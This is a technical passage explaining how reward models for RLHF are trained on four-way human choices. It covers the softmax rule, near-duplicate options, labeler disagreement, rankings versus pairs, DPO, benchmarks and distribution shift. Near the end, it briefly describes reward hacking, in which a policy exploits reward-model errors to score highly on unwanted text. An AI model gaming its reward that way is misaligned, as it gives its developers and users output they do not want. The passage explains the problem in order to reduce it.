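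If two people answered the example query independently, with the probabilities in the table, they would pick the same continuation 36% of the time. Doubling all four rewards, which has the same effect as halving the noise, changes the probabilities to 0.776, 0.128, 0.070 and 0.026 and raises agreement to 62%. In the 2019 figures for sentiment, pairs of labelers agreed 38% of the time and the paper's authors 62%. Real queries vary and this one is invented, but the comparison suggests that a reward model trained on the authors' choices could have had gaps about twice as large as one trained on the labelers' choices, even if both groups had exactly the same taste.

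Careless labelers who click at random have a different effect from wider Gumbel noise. Suppose half the labelers follow those sharper probabilities and the other half click at random. The combined shares are 0.513, 0.189, 0.160 and 0.138. Fitting these shares shrinks the gap between y₀ and y₂ roughly by half, from 2.4 to about 1.2, and the gap between y₂ and y₃ much further, from 1.0 to 0.15. Random clicking mostly hides the differences among the worse options, because they rarely win otherwise and random clicks make up most of their wins.

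If labelers always agree on the best text, the scale of the rewards has no natural limit. The larger the number we multiply every reward by, the closer the probability of the pick gets to 1 and the loss to zero. Pukdee and colleagues prove the corresponding result for pairs made up of the best response and either a random or the worst one. If the choices are consistent and the reward function is unbounded, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between rewards grow. One of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments comes close to this case by replacing people with a sentiment classifier that always picks the continuation it scores highest. Even there, a real network can't predict every pick, and its mistakes limit the gaps.

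The scale of the reward matters because policy training subtracts a KL penalty, weighted by β, from it. The same β restrains the policy less when the scale is larger, which is one reason to normalise the rewards before training the policy.

### Near copies split the vote

Economists have known since at least 1960 that Luce's axiom, also called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), fails when some of the options are close substitutes. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, credit the standard example to Gerard Debreu. In Betancourt's version, commuters choose between driving and a blue bus. The bus company then adds a second bus, identical except for its red paint. Existing bus riders should divide between the two buses and drivers should keep driving, but under IIA some drivers would also switch to the red bus.

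The same thing can happen with four continuations. Suppose that in three continuations of the bakery story the aunt looks up and laughs, with slight differences in wording, and in the fourth a small dog runs up wagging its tail. Suppose also that people like the aunt and the dog equally. The four rewards are then equal, so the softmax rule gives the dog a 25% chance of being chosen. But a labeler who first decides between the aunt and the dog, and then picks a wording, would choose the dog half the time.

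Training on such choices pushes the rewards away from what people feel. People choose the dog half the time and each version of the aunt one sixth of the time. To match these shares, r has to put the dog ahead by ln 3, about 1.1, just because it is unlike the other options. It would then predict that the dog beats any single version of the aunt 75% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

Identical copies of options cause a problem for the softmax rule only when some options have more copies than others. Yellott imagines a person choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then between the same number of identical servings of each. The total chance of choosing coffee should be the same in both cases, and under the softmax rule it is.

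The four continuations are likely to be similar because the same network generates them from the same prompt at a low temperature. Ziegler and colleagues say that similar outputs play a large role in their training data. With online collection, many of the samples come from the policy, and they are even more alike if the policy has settled into one way of writing.

Xu and colleagues worked out when this would reverse a ranking. In their model there are two kinds of text, and each person likes one kind and is indifferent between texts of that kind. Let q be the share of the language model's samples that are of the common kind. With four options per query, the reward model ranks the common kind lower unless the share of people who prefer it is above

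(q − q⁴) / [1 − q⁴ − (1 − q)⁴]

This is the average share of common-kind options in sets that contain both kinds, because a reward model that gives both kinds equal reward predicts that each will win in proportion to the number of times it appears. If the common kind wins less often than that, minimizing the loss lowers its reward, even if most people prefer it.

| Share of samples of the common kind | Share of people who must prefer it |
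|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 64% |
| 80% | 66% |
| 90% | 71% |

With pairs, the threshold is always 50%. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, 60% of people preferred the common kind, which made up 80% of the samples. Policies trained on pairs came to write that kind almost all the time, while policies trained on larger sets switched to the other kind. The results were this extreme partly because, in their set-up, the penalty for moving away from the original model counts for less as the dataset grows. With a fixed β, the same error in the reward would move the policy only part of the way.

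The researchers also tried this with real language models. The only prompt was "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", to which GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the labelers, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and to try to learn more the other 70%. They trained one reward model on 800 pairs, with one answer from each system, and another on 800 sets of four, with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The simulated labelers picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both formats. The reward model trained on pairs predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of new pairs. The one trained on sets of four did worse than chance and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

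The arithmetic is the same as for the aunt and the dog. Three GPT-4 answers share 70% of the picks, so each gets about 23%, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%.

This shows that the failure can happen in a real reward model, but the design made it especially likely. Every set had exactly three answers of one kind and one of the other, which raises the threshold to 75%. If a single model had sampled all four answers at random, each with a three-in-four chance of being the informative kind, the threshold would have been 64%. A 70% majority would then have been enough for the reward model to rank the two kinds correctly, though with too small a gap. Ziegler and colleagues sampled at random, so their reward models were probably more at risk of shrunken gaps than of reversed rankings.

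### Labelers who want different things

The softmax rule also treats disagreement as noise around a shared set of rewards, but labelers may have lasting differences in taste. For example, some may care most about accuracy in a summary and others about coverage. The stored record doesn't include who answered, so the reward model can't learn that there are two groups.

Suppose a query contains an accurate but narrow summary, a complete but careless one, a balanced one, and a fourth that hardly anyone would pick. Suppose also that 40% of labelers rank the narrow summary first, 35% the complete one and 25% the balanced one, and that everyone who doesn't rank the balanced one first ranks it second. In pairwise comparisons, the balanced summary would beat the narrow one 60% to 40% and the complete one 65% to 35%. But labelers name only their favourite, so the balanced summary gets the fewest picks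 of the three, and the softmax loss gives it a reward 0.47 below that of the narrow one. A policy trained on this reward would move away from the balanced summary, even though it is the one most people would accept.

The example works even if no two of these summaries are near copies. It works because labelers who like the narrow summary more than average like the complete one less. Independent Gumbel noise rules out this correlation.

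According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling many people's choices produces a single score that depends on how the researchers sampled the options, what they asked and which loss they used, not a neutral human preference. In this case the score also depends on how many queries each labeler answered, because each label counts once, apart from the repeated queries. A labeler who answers 500 queries therefore has ten times the influence of one who answers 50.

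### What could be done about it

The reward model is a large neural network that can learn almost any function of the text, but it scores each continuation without seeing the other three. For any single set of four, it can still reproduce any shares of picks, provided none is zero, by giving each continuation a reward equal to the log of its share. The difficulty comes when a text appears in different sets, because the dog gets the same reward whether the other continuations include three versions of the aunt or only one, however large the network is.

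More varied samples help directly. Betancourt suggests leaving out options that are too similar to the others, and a program could redraw any continuation that nearly repeats another. Raising the temperature would also make the samples more varied, but the text would be worse. Neither measure addresses differences in taste between labelers.

Alternatively, researchers can replace the choice model. A nested logit groups similar options, so that two buses compete mainly with each other rather than with cars. A correlated probit uses normal disturbances and estimates their correlations. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that researchers can't recover these correlations from choices between pairs. For example, if all the options are equally good on average, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are. Researchers can recover them from choices among three. So a choice among four contains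 some of the information needed to correct the softmax rule, but the softmax loss doesn't use it.

That information would have been hard to get in 2019. The proof combines choices among three texts with choices between two of the same texts, and Betancourt points out more generally that nobody can learn how options substitute for one another from a single fixed set. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers always saw four options, and a given continuation normally appeared in only one query. A correlated model would have had to predict from the texts alone which ones people would treat as substitutes.

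Tang and Feng tested another alternative, a Mallows model, in which the chance of a pick depends only on an option's rank in the set and not on the size of the gaps between options. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best of five responses, without a separate reward model, using either this rule or the logit rule. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge model compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the Mallows version won 51.2% of comparisons and the logit version won 48.1%. After a correction for length, the logit version led by 41.3% to 39.2%. The Mallows version led by about three points on the researchers' own test prompts and by less than one on a benchmark of hard technical questions.

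These results suggest that the choice rule makes some difference, but they don't show the effect of near copies or of labelers with different tastes. A reward model made the picks by scoring each response separately, so near copies couldn't split the vote, and the picks didn't average over groups of people.

A bigger change is to replace the single score with a network that reads two responses together and predicts which one people will prefer, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes. An ideal network of this kind doesn't depend on which samples researchers trained it on. A reward model does, because the single number it gives each text is a compromise between comparisons, weighted toward the common ones. The network can also represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of rewards can. But the policy then has no fixed number to maximise,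 and researchers have to train it against other policies.

Xu and colleagues mention turning each pick into several pairs as a remedy that takes fewer resources, but they warn that this may have its own flaws.

How much these failures affected the 2019 models is unknown. The experiment with the sentiment classifier can't help answer this, since the classifier's choices are consistent and reflect a single preference. A fairly cheap direct test would be to show new labelers just two of the continuations from each of several sets of four that labelers had already judged, and check whether the odds of choosing one over the other stay the same.

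## One pick of four compared with pairs and rankings

Ziegler and colleagues could have asked labelers for less by showing two continuations at a time, or for more by having them rank all four. When a labeler picks y₀ from four, the choice implies that they prefer it to each of y₁, y₂ and y₃. That covers three of the six possible pairs, but leaves the labeler's preferences among y₁, y₂ and y₃ unknown.

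### What each kind of answer is worth

A full ranking of four texts carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders. A pick of one text from four carries at most 2 bits, and a choice between two texts carries at most 1.

These figures only count the possible answers. Fisher information is a better guide to how many labels researchers need, because it measures how precisely they can estimate the rewards from a large number of answers. If one kind of answer has twice the Fisher information of another, half as many answers of that kind give the same precision.

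Under the softmax rule, a single choice provides information equal to P(i) × P(j) about the gap between rᵢ and rⱼ. If all the texts are equally good, a pair provides ½ × ½, or 1/4, about its one gap. A pick of four provides ¼ × ¼, or 1/16, about each of six gaps. Its total is 3/8, which is 1.5 times as much as a pair, although a pick of four can carry up to twice as many bits. A full ranking amounts to three choices in a row: the best of four, the best of the remaining three, and the better of the last two. Its total is 3/8 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 23/24, about 3.8 times as much as a pair.

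| Answer | Maximum bits | Pairwise preferences implied | Worth in pairs, if all texts are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pick of four | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Full ranking of four | 4.6 | 6 | 3.8 |

These figures weaken the argument that four options save reading time. For TL;DR, four summaries take 23% more reading than two and provide 50% more information, which is a clear gain. For the style tasks, four options take 43% more reading, so the gain almost disappears. Full rankings would have been much more efficient if labelers could have produced them with little extra effort, but ranking the three options not chosen also takes time.

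When the texts differ in quality, a pick mostly gives information about the best ones. In the worked example with rewards of 1.2, 0.3, 0.0 and −0.5, a pick of four gives 0.114 of information about the gap between the top two and only 0.015 about the gap between the bottom two. Asking about those pairs directly would give 0.205 and 0.235. A reward model trained on picks should therefore learn to tell good texts from very good ones sooner than poor texts from terrible ones.

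Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied data in which people report only the best of m items. They gave each of d items its own unknown score and worked out the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve after n answers. The squared error is of order d²/n for any small fixed m, and changing m affects only the constant factor. They leave open which m is best, partly because choices get noisier as the number of options grows, and they cite a recommendation to show people no more than seven.

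The constant still matters to anyone who pays for labels, because at a factor of 1.5, 60,000 picks would be as informative as 90,000 pairs. The theory also assumes that chains of comparisons link every item to every other, which happens when items recur across sets. Ziegler and colleagues' continuations rarely recurred, so the links have to come from the network, which gives similar texts similar scores.

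Rankings have worked better than picks in experiments outside language. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compares them on a simulated car and lunar lander, with 25 queries per run. With three or five options in each query, the learner found the true reward faster from rankings than from picks. A ranking of three options did as well as a pick from five, which roughly fits the maximum information in each answer, 2.6 bits for the ranking and 2.3 for the pick.

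### Splitting one pick into three pairs

Researchers who have collected picks can still train with the Bradley–Terry loss. They turn each pick into three pairs with the same winner and add up the three terms. To see whether this gives the right rewards, compare the probabilities of picking i and j from the same set:

P(i) / P(j) = exp(rᵢ − rⱼ)

The softmax denominator cancels in the ratio of the probabilities of picking i and j. Among queries in which the labeler picked one of the two, the odds of i over j are therefore the Bradley–Terry odds. The loss includes a term for i and j only in those queries, because picking another text gives no preference between them. On average, each term and their sum are smallest when the gaps in reward are the true ones. With enough data, the split loss therefore leads to the same rewards as the softmax loss.

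Adding the terms is incorrect because the three comparisons share a winner, so they aren't independent. Suppose all four texts are equally good, so the true probability of picking y₀ is 1/4. Each pairwise probability is 1/2, and multiplying the three gives 1/8. The correct product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. If y₀ has already beaten y₁, this labeler probably likes it more than most people do, so its chance of beating y₂ rises to 2/3. After two wins, its chance of beating y₃ is 3/4.

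When rewards are equal, the mistake amounts to counting every pick twice. The split loss has a gradient of 1/2 on each loser and −3/2 on the winner, twice the softmax loss's 1/4 and −3/4. Halving the learning rate would correct for this, but anyone who used the split loss to estimate the uncertainty in the rewards would treat the dataset as twice as large as it is.

When rewards differ, the two losses also distribute the correction differently. Here are the gradients for the worked example when the labeler picks y₁:

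| Continuation | Reward | Softmax gradient | Split gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₀ | 1.2 | 0.529 | 0.711 |
| y₁ (picked) | 0.3 | −0.785 | −1.447 |
| y₂ | 0.0 | 0.159 | 0.426 |
| y₃ | −0.5 | 0.097 | 0.310 |

The softmax loss puts 67% of the downward push on y₀, the text that the model had wrongly favoured. The split loss puts 49% there and more on texts that the model already scored below the winner. A mistaken click can also do more damage under the split loss, because the gradient on the winner can approach 3 in magnitude instead of 1.

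Splitting picks doesn't solve the problem of near copies, because it can't recover comparisons the labelers never made. In the bakery example, the dog gets half the picks and each aunt a sixth. Among the queries in which either the dog or one particular aunt won, the dog wins three times out of four. The split loss therefore puts the dog ahead by ln 3, the same error as before. In Xu and colleagues' model with two kinds of text, the majority needed to avoid a reversed ranking is also unchanged.

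### Full rankings and the cost of splitting them

If labelers rank all four texts, researchers can apply the softmax rule repeatedly, which gives the Plackett–Luce model. The probability of a ranking is the probability that labelers pick its first text from all four, times the probability that they pick its second from the remaining three, times the probability that they pick its third from the last two. In the worked example, the probability of the order y₀, y₁, y₂, y₃ is 0.529 × 0.457 × 0.622, or 0.15. If all four texts were equally good, it would be 0.04.

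Alternatively, they can split each ranking into all its pairs (six pairs for four texts) and use the Bradley–Terry loss. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared the two methods in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assumed that labelers follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and continuation. One can get such features by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model and leaving the rest unchanged.

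Both methods converge on the true weights as the number of rankings grows. Zhu and colleagues proved that the full likelihood is asymptotically more efficient, so with a large dataset its estimates vary less around the truth. For smaller datasets they have only upper limits on the error, and the limit for the full likelihood gets worse as the number of texts per ranking increases. They think this is because their proof is loose, not because the method is weaker.

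The theorem doesn't give the size of the advantage in practice. If the texts are equally good, one can calculate it from the variance of each method's gradient. Splitting the rankings then raises the number needed for the same precision by about 6% with four texts and 14% with nine. This loss is small compared with the gain from collecting rankings. Real reward models also depart from the theorem's assumptions, because training changes the whole network, not just the weights on fixed features.

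Splitting rankings into pairs can even be the better method when labelers don't follow the Plackett–Luce model. Suppose the people in the bakery example rank all four continuations and keep the three aunts together. Half of them put the dog first and half put it last. The dog then beats each aunt half the time, so the split loss correctly gives the dog and the aunts equal rewards. The full likelihood puts the dog 0.42 below the aunts, because a last place counts as three lost choices and a first place as only one win. Splitting also gives the balanced summary from the earlier example the highest reward, because it beats each rival in a majority of rankings.

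*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) tested both losses on the same kind of rankings. A simulated robot arm learned to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can read images, ranked three, four or five pictures of the scene by how close the task was to completion. With four pictures, the full likelihood gave success rates of 86%, 48% and 41% on the three tasks, and splitting gave 84%, 52% and 45%. The same number of queries with only two pictures each gave 89%, 39% and 38%.

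After a correction for multiple tests, none of the nine comparisons between the full likelihood and splitting was statistically significant. The largest gap was in button pressing with five pictures, where the full likelihood led by 26% to 7%. Katkuri and colleagues take this as a sign that keeping the ranking whole can help. But the uncorrected p-value was 0.045, and with nine independent tests there is more than a one-in-three chance of at least one p-value that low when no difference exists. Each condition had only five runs, and results varied widely between them, so the experiment could also have missed a real advantage. Katkuri and colleagues also describe work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which splitting took less computation and gave better results than the full likelihood.

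### OpenAI's move to pairs and then to rankings

OpenAI soon stopped using single picks from four. When Stiennon and colleagues went back to pairs in 2020, they changed so much else about the labeling that their results don't show how much the format mattered.

For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI had labelers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt to collect comparisons faster. The researchers then split each ranking into all its pairs. A ranking of four gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the 33,000 prompts in the training data would have produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

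The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, which caused the reward model to overfit when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. After a single pass, it fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so the network was updated up to eight separate times on the same text in that pass.

They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. The network then processes each response only once before the scores are compared, and each prompt has the same weight however many responses it has. The reward model stopped overfitting and predicted new judgments much better. Averaging stops a ranking of nine responses from counting as 36 separate judgments, though the pairs are still not independent. Ziegler and colleagues' softmax loss avoids the problem because it has one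 term per query.

Later academic work has often kept less of the ranking. Tang and Feng describe a common practice in which a reward model scores several responses to a prompt and researchers train on only the best and worst. This gives a clear preference but discards the responses in between.

### The softmax loss without a reward model

The logit rule that Tang and Feng tested against a Mallows model is the softmax loss, applied in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO relies on a mathematical link between rewards and policies. The policy with the best balance of reward and KL penalty gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Reading this backward, any policy has an implied reward:

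r(x, y) = β · ln[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + c(x)

The term c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when responses to that prompt are compared. Ordinary DPO puts the implied reward into the Bradley–Terry loss. Tang and Feng put it into the softmax loss, so that training makes the chosen response more likely relative to all the others in its set.

The same experiment included ordinary DPO, which used the best and worst of the five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. The softmax version used all five responses, with the best one marked. Another version of DPO used the seven pairs per prompt that follow from knowing the best and second-best responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against a fixed opponent. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 technical questions.

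| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 1.5 hours |
| DPO, all implied pairs | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 11.5 hours |
| Softmax, best of five | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 3.5 hours |
| Softmax, best and second best | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 3.5 hours |

The softmax version's eight-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 disappears after the correction for length, so much of it probably came from longer answers. On Arena-Hard, it led by three points with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, with overlapping margins of error, but DPO was slightly ahead, by 25.9 to 25.1, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Training the softmax version on the second-best response as well as the best made no clear difference to its results.

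Training on all the implied pairs took the longest and gave the worst results. Overfitting could explain this, as it did for InstructGPT's reward model, since in both cases each response appears in several pairs. Tang and Feng didn't test that explanation.

Their comparison of DPO with the softmax loss also changes both the loss and the number of responses per prompt, since the softmax version learned from five responses and ordinary DPO from two. The preferences came from a reward model, which can rank five responses as easily as it can pick one. With human labelers, the results would also depend on how much longer people take to judge more responses and how many more mistakes they make.

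### Four-way choices as a test of reward models

Choices among four are also used to test reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them questions people had asked chatbots. In five of its six parts, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones. A reward model scores the four separately and passes if it gives the good one the highest score. The benchmark uses four responses because guessing then succeeds only 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a pair, which leaves more room to tell reward models apart.

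The sixth part covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it does better if its scores for the right ones are similar. A test that accepted only one answer would penalise a model for scoring "red" and "green" equally.

The benchmark resembles Ziegler and colleagues' queries in form, but most of its responses could be checked for accuracy, for following instructions or for staying on topic, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' labelers chose by taste. The reward models that Malik and colleagues trained for the project also learned from pairs, so only the test uses the four-way format.

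A reward model's score on the benchmark is a good guide to how well it will pick responses. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the selected responses was 0.87. This task closely resembles the benchmark, because in both the reward model only has to find the best text in a fixed set.

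The link between benchmark scores and the results of reinforcement learning is much weaker. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies. But among reward models built from the same model family as the policy and trained on similar prompts, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced about the same result, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO.

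Several reward models with higher benchmark scores gave worse policies because they started from a different model than the policy did. Malik and colleagues therefore suggest using the top reward model's training recipe on a model related to the policy, rather than simply using the top reward model itself. Ziegler and colleagues met this condition in 2019, since their reward model and policy both started as copies of ρ.

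## Training and retraining the reward model

The reward model r is a copy of ρ with the last layer replaced by a much smaller one. In both models, GPT-2's 36 layers turn each token into a vector of 1,280 numbers that reflects the token and everything before it. The language model's last layer then turns this vector into 50,257 scores, one for each possible token. The reward model's last layer instead multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, then adds the results and a constant (the bias) to get a single number.

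### One number at the last token

The network reads the prompt and continuation as one text and outputs a number at every token. Hugging Face's reproduction shows that the original code keeps only the last number. Each number can depend only on the text up to that token, so only the last one can reflect the whole continuation. The number at "bakery", for example, is the same whether the text goes on to say that the aunt laughs or that the shop is empty.

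The loss uses only the number at the last token, so the numbers at earlier tokens need not mean anything. In a 2024 replication of Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, Hugging Face printed all the numbers for one summary. They included −4.87 at the first token, 0.24 just before the end-of-text marker and 0.65 at the marker. For every model tested, the numbers before the marker were almost always negative, so they can't serve as a running score. According to Lambert, a small linear layer on the last token is still the usual design.

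The new layer's weights start at random values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√1281, or about 0.028, and its bias starts at 0. The weights are small because the layer adds up 1,280 products. If the numbers in the vector are each about 1 in size, that sum has a standard deviation of about 1.

An untrained r therefore gives meaningless scores, but the layers below already represent a good deal about the text because they learned to predict what comes next. Training r adjusts all the layers. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that pretraining may explain why the style tasks needed so few labels, and cite earlier work in which a pretrained model learned to classify sentiment from very few examples.

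### One pass through the labels

The researchers trained r with Adam, a standard algorithm that adapts the size of each parameter's steps to its recent gradients. The learning rate, which sets the overall step size, started at 1.77 × 10⁻⁵ and fell to zero during training. Each update used a batch of 8 four-way choices for the style tasks and 32 for summarisation. One pass through the data (an epoch) therefore took 625 updates for 5,000 style labels and 1,875 for 60,000 summarisation labels.

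Training stopped after one epoch to avoid overfitting. The network has 774 million parameters, and 5,000 picks carry at most 10,000 bits of information, so it could easily memorise which continuation won each time. On a second pass, it could use those memorised answers to lower the loss without getting better at scoring new text. During a single pass, nearly every query is new to the network (the exceptions are queries sent to several labelers), so the training loss also gives a fair idea of how well r predicts new choices.

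Dropout, another common defence against overfitting, switches off random parts of the network during training so that the rest can't rely on them. Ziegler and colleagues used it for their supervised summarisers, where a rate of 0.1 worked best, but turned it off for the reward model r. Lambert says that training for one epoch is still the most common practice.

### Fixing the scale

Because the softmax loss depends only on differences between rewards, the scores can have any average. Their spread depends on the noise in the labelers' choices and on how much the network learned in one pass. Two equally useful reward models could produce scores with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2.

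The same β would restrain the policy less if the reward model's scores were larger. With β = 0.1, the value for CNN/Daily Mail, one extra unit of reward offsets the penalty for a rise of 10 in the log of π(y|x)/ρ(y|x). If the same reward model's scores were twice as large, the reward would offset a rise of 20. If the scale varied between reward models, the researchers would have to choose a new β for each one.

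Normalising the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 avoids this. The program samples prompts from the task, has ρ continue them, and scores the results. If the scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, it sets a gain g and a bias b:

g = 1/σ and b = −gμ

normalised reward = g · r + b

This b is separate from the bias in the last layer. Suppose four continuations (the real program uses many more) have raw scores of 1.3, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.7. Their mean is 2.0 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so g = 2 and b = −4. The normalised rewards are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4, which have mean 0 and variance 1.

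The code normalizes the reward model r to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before training, to put the random layer on a known scale, and again afterwards, because training changes the scale. It always uses samples from the original model, ρ, so an average reward of 2 means that r scores the policy's text two standard deviations above the original model's average.

After the second rescaling, the rewards are no longer calibrated predictions of what people will pick. The softmax loss trained r so that gaps between rewards give the probabilities of labelers' choices, and multiplying by g changes those gaps. In the example, the raw gap between the scores 2.1 and 1.3 corresponds to a 69% chance that people would choose the better text in a pair. After normalisation, the same formula gives 83%. The ranking stays the same, and policy training needs only rewards on a stable scale.

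The standard deviation also includes differences between prompts, which the choices can't measure. If those differences made up half the variance, the rewards for continuations of a single prompt would have a standard deviation of about 0.71. The same β would then restrain the policy somewhat more than it would if that standard deviation were 1.

### Why r and π are separate networks

The reward model and the policy start from the same parameters and read the same text, so one network could serve as both, with one last layer for the next token and another for the reward. This would avoid training two networks of 774 million parameters, and the program could process each text once instead of twice. Ziegler and colleagues saw two further possible advantages. Training the network to generate text might help it predict rewards, and a reward model that improved along with the policy might be harder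 to exploit.

Several attempts to use one network for both the policy π and the reward model r failed because of an imbalance in the data. The policy trained on two million episodes (an episode is one prompt and the policy's continuation), but r had only one label for every 33 episodes on the summarisation tasks and one for every 400 on the style tasks. If a shared network sees each label once, the updates for writing overwhelm what it has learned about judging. If it goes through the labels many times, it overfits. With separate networks, r can stop after one epoch while π continues training for as long as necessary.

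### Shared networks in 2025 and 2026

Ziegler and colleagues hoped that later work would overcome this problem. Recent systems have combined the two roles, mostly by changing the data to avoid the imbalance.

In *URPO* (2025), Lu, Wang and colleagues trained one seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to write responses and to judge them. It has no separate reward layer. To judge, the model reads a question with several responses and writes a score for each. Its reward for judging is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs it puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. If it ranks three responses and gets one pair wrong, τ is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. For each open-ended request, it writes eight responses and scores them itself, and those scores are the rewards for writing.

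The training data contained preference rankings, problems with checkable answers and open-ended requests in equal parts, so judging made up a third of the training instead of a tiny fraction. The first 100 steps left out the open-ended requests so the model could practice judging before it had to judge its own answers. The preference data came from five public collections.

The combined model scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval 2. A policy trained with a separate reward model that also writes out its scores got 42.24, and one trained with a conventional reward model, which outputs one number, got 36.40. On mathematics tests, the combined model averaged 35.66, against 32.66 and 32.08 for the other two, so sharing did not damage the policy here. It is less clear that sharing produced a better judge. Lu and colleagues report 85.15 on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, against 83.55 for the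 best separate reward model. But the 85.15 came from a version trained without open-ended requests, which scored only 31.43 on AlpacaEval 2. They don't give a RewardBench score for the version that scored 44.84.

Another version, trained without human preference data, scored 62.39 on RewardBench, not far above the untrained model's 57.22. A shared network still needs plenty of outside judgments for tasks that depend on taste.

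On tasks with checkable answers, the policy's own attempts can supply the judgments. In *SPARK*, Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025) used a program to mark each attempt right or wrong, then trained the same model on the marked attempts to recognise correct answers, choose between two answers and repair wrong ones. Every episode produces its own label, so labels can't run out. Training raised the average score of their seven-billion-parameter model for text and images from 49.1 to 58.8 on seven mathematics benchmarks, and from 42.0 to 54.1 on tests of judging. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without the training in judging, reached 55.2 and 50.0, so it accounts for much of the gain.

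Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, tried a version of this method on a three-billion-parameter model that writes Python. They froze the original model and trained one small set of added weights on both writing and judging code. After five rounds, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.0822, about 34 times the 0.0024 they measured when they trained on writing alone, even though the penalty for drifting was higher. On a separate benchmark, the model trained on both tasks solved 77.1% of the problems, while the writing-only model and the original model each solved 79.6%. By the sixth round, the model trained on both tasks solved more of its training problems than at any earlier point, but it still scored below the original model on the separate benchmark.

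The drift looks like the interference one would expect when two tasks train the same weights. But the test results differ by only about four problems out of 164, and each method was run only once. Batjargal and Tomuro also turned off training in recognising correct answers, and gave choosing between two answers a weight of only 0.05, compared with 1 for repairing code. Their experiment therefore shows more about learning to write and repair code with shared weights than about learning to judge it.

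These experiments show that one network can serve as both policy and reward model when judgments are plentiful or a program can generate them. None of them repeats the 2019 setting, in which the same network had to learn a reward layer from tens of thousands of human choices and a policy from millions of episodes.

Other researchers keep two models but update both during policy training. *Cooper* (2025) keeps training the reward model on answers that simple rules accept as correct, because those rules rarely accept a wrong answer. This reduced reward hacking, in which the policy earns high rewards for output that people don't want. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes R2M, which passes some of the policy's internal activations to the reward model so that it can adapt to changes in the policy without the two models sharing all their parameters.

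### Scoring texts that nobody has labeled

These methods address distribution shift, a problem that sharing was partly meant to solve. Under offline collection, r is trained only on continuations sampled from ρ, but it then has to score continuations from π, which become less like r's training data as π changes.

In the bakery example, r might learn that a laugh or a hug usually wins, because ρ writes at most one of them in a sentence and the other options are duller. The policy then learns to write sentences in which everyone laughs and hugs repeatedly. No labeler has compared such a sentence with a more restrained one, so its score is an extrapolation. Policy training also makes these errors more common than they would be by chance, because it raises the probability of whatever scores well, including texts that r scores too highly.

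More labels from ρ don't necessarily help, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If the network can't represent people's preferences exactly, training makes its errors smallest where the data is densest. Unlimited labels from ρ would give the best possible fit for ρ's texts, which is generally different from the best fit for π's. They illustrated this with a very small reward network on a problem with two-dimensional actions. The network became less accurate as the policy changed, and the policy's true reward rose and then fell.

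Their remedy uses the old labels again with different weights. If y₊ is the continuation a person chose from a pair and y₋ the other, the record's weight is

w = [π(y₊|x) · π(y₋|x)] / [ρ(y₊|x) · ρ(y₋|x)]

If π is three times as likely as ρ to generate the first text and twice as likely to generate the second, the record gets a weight of six. For a four-way choice, the weight is the product of four ratios. Retraining r with these weights approximates training on texts from π and requires no new labels, but it can't add information about texts absent from the labeled data.

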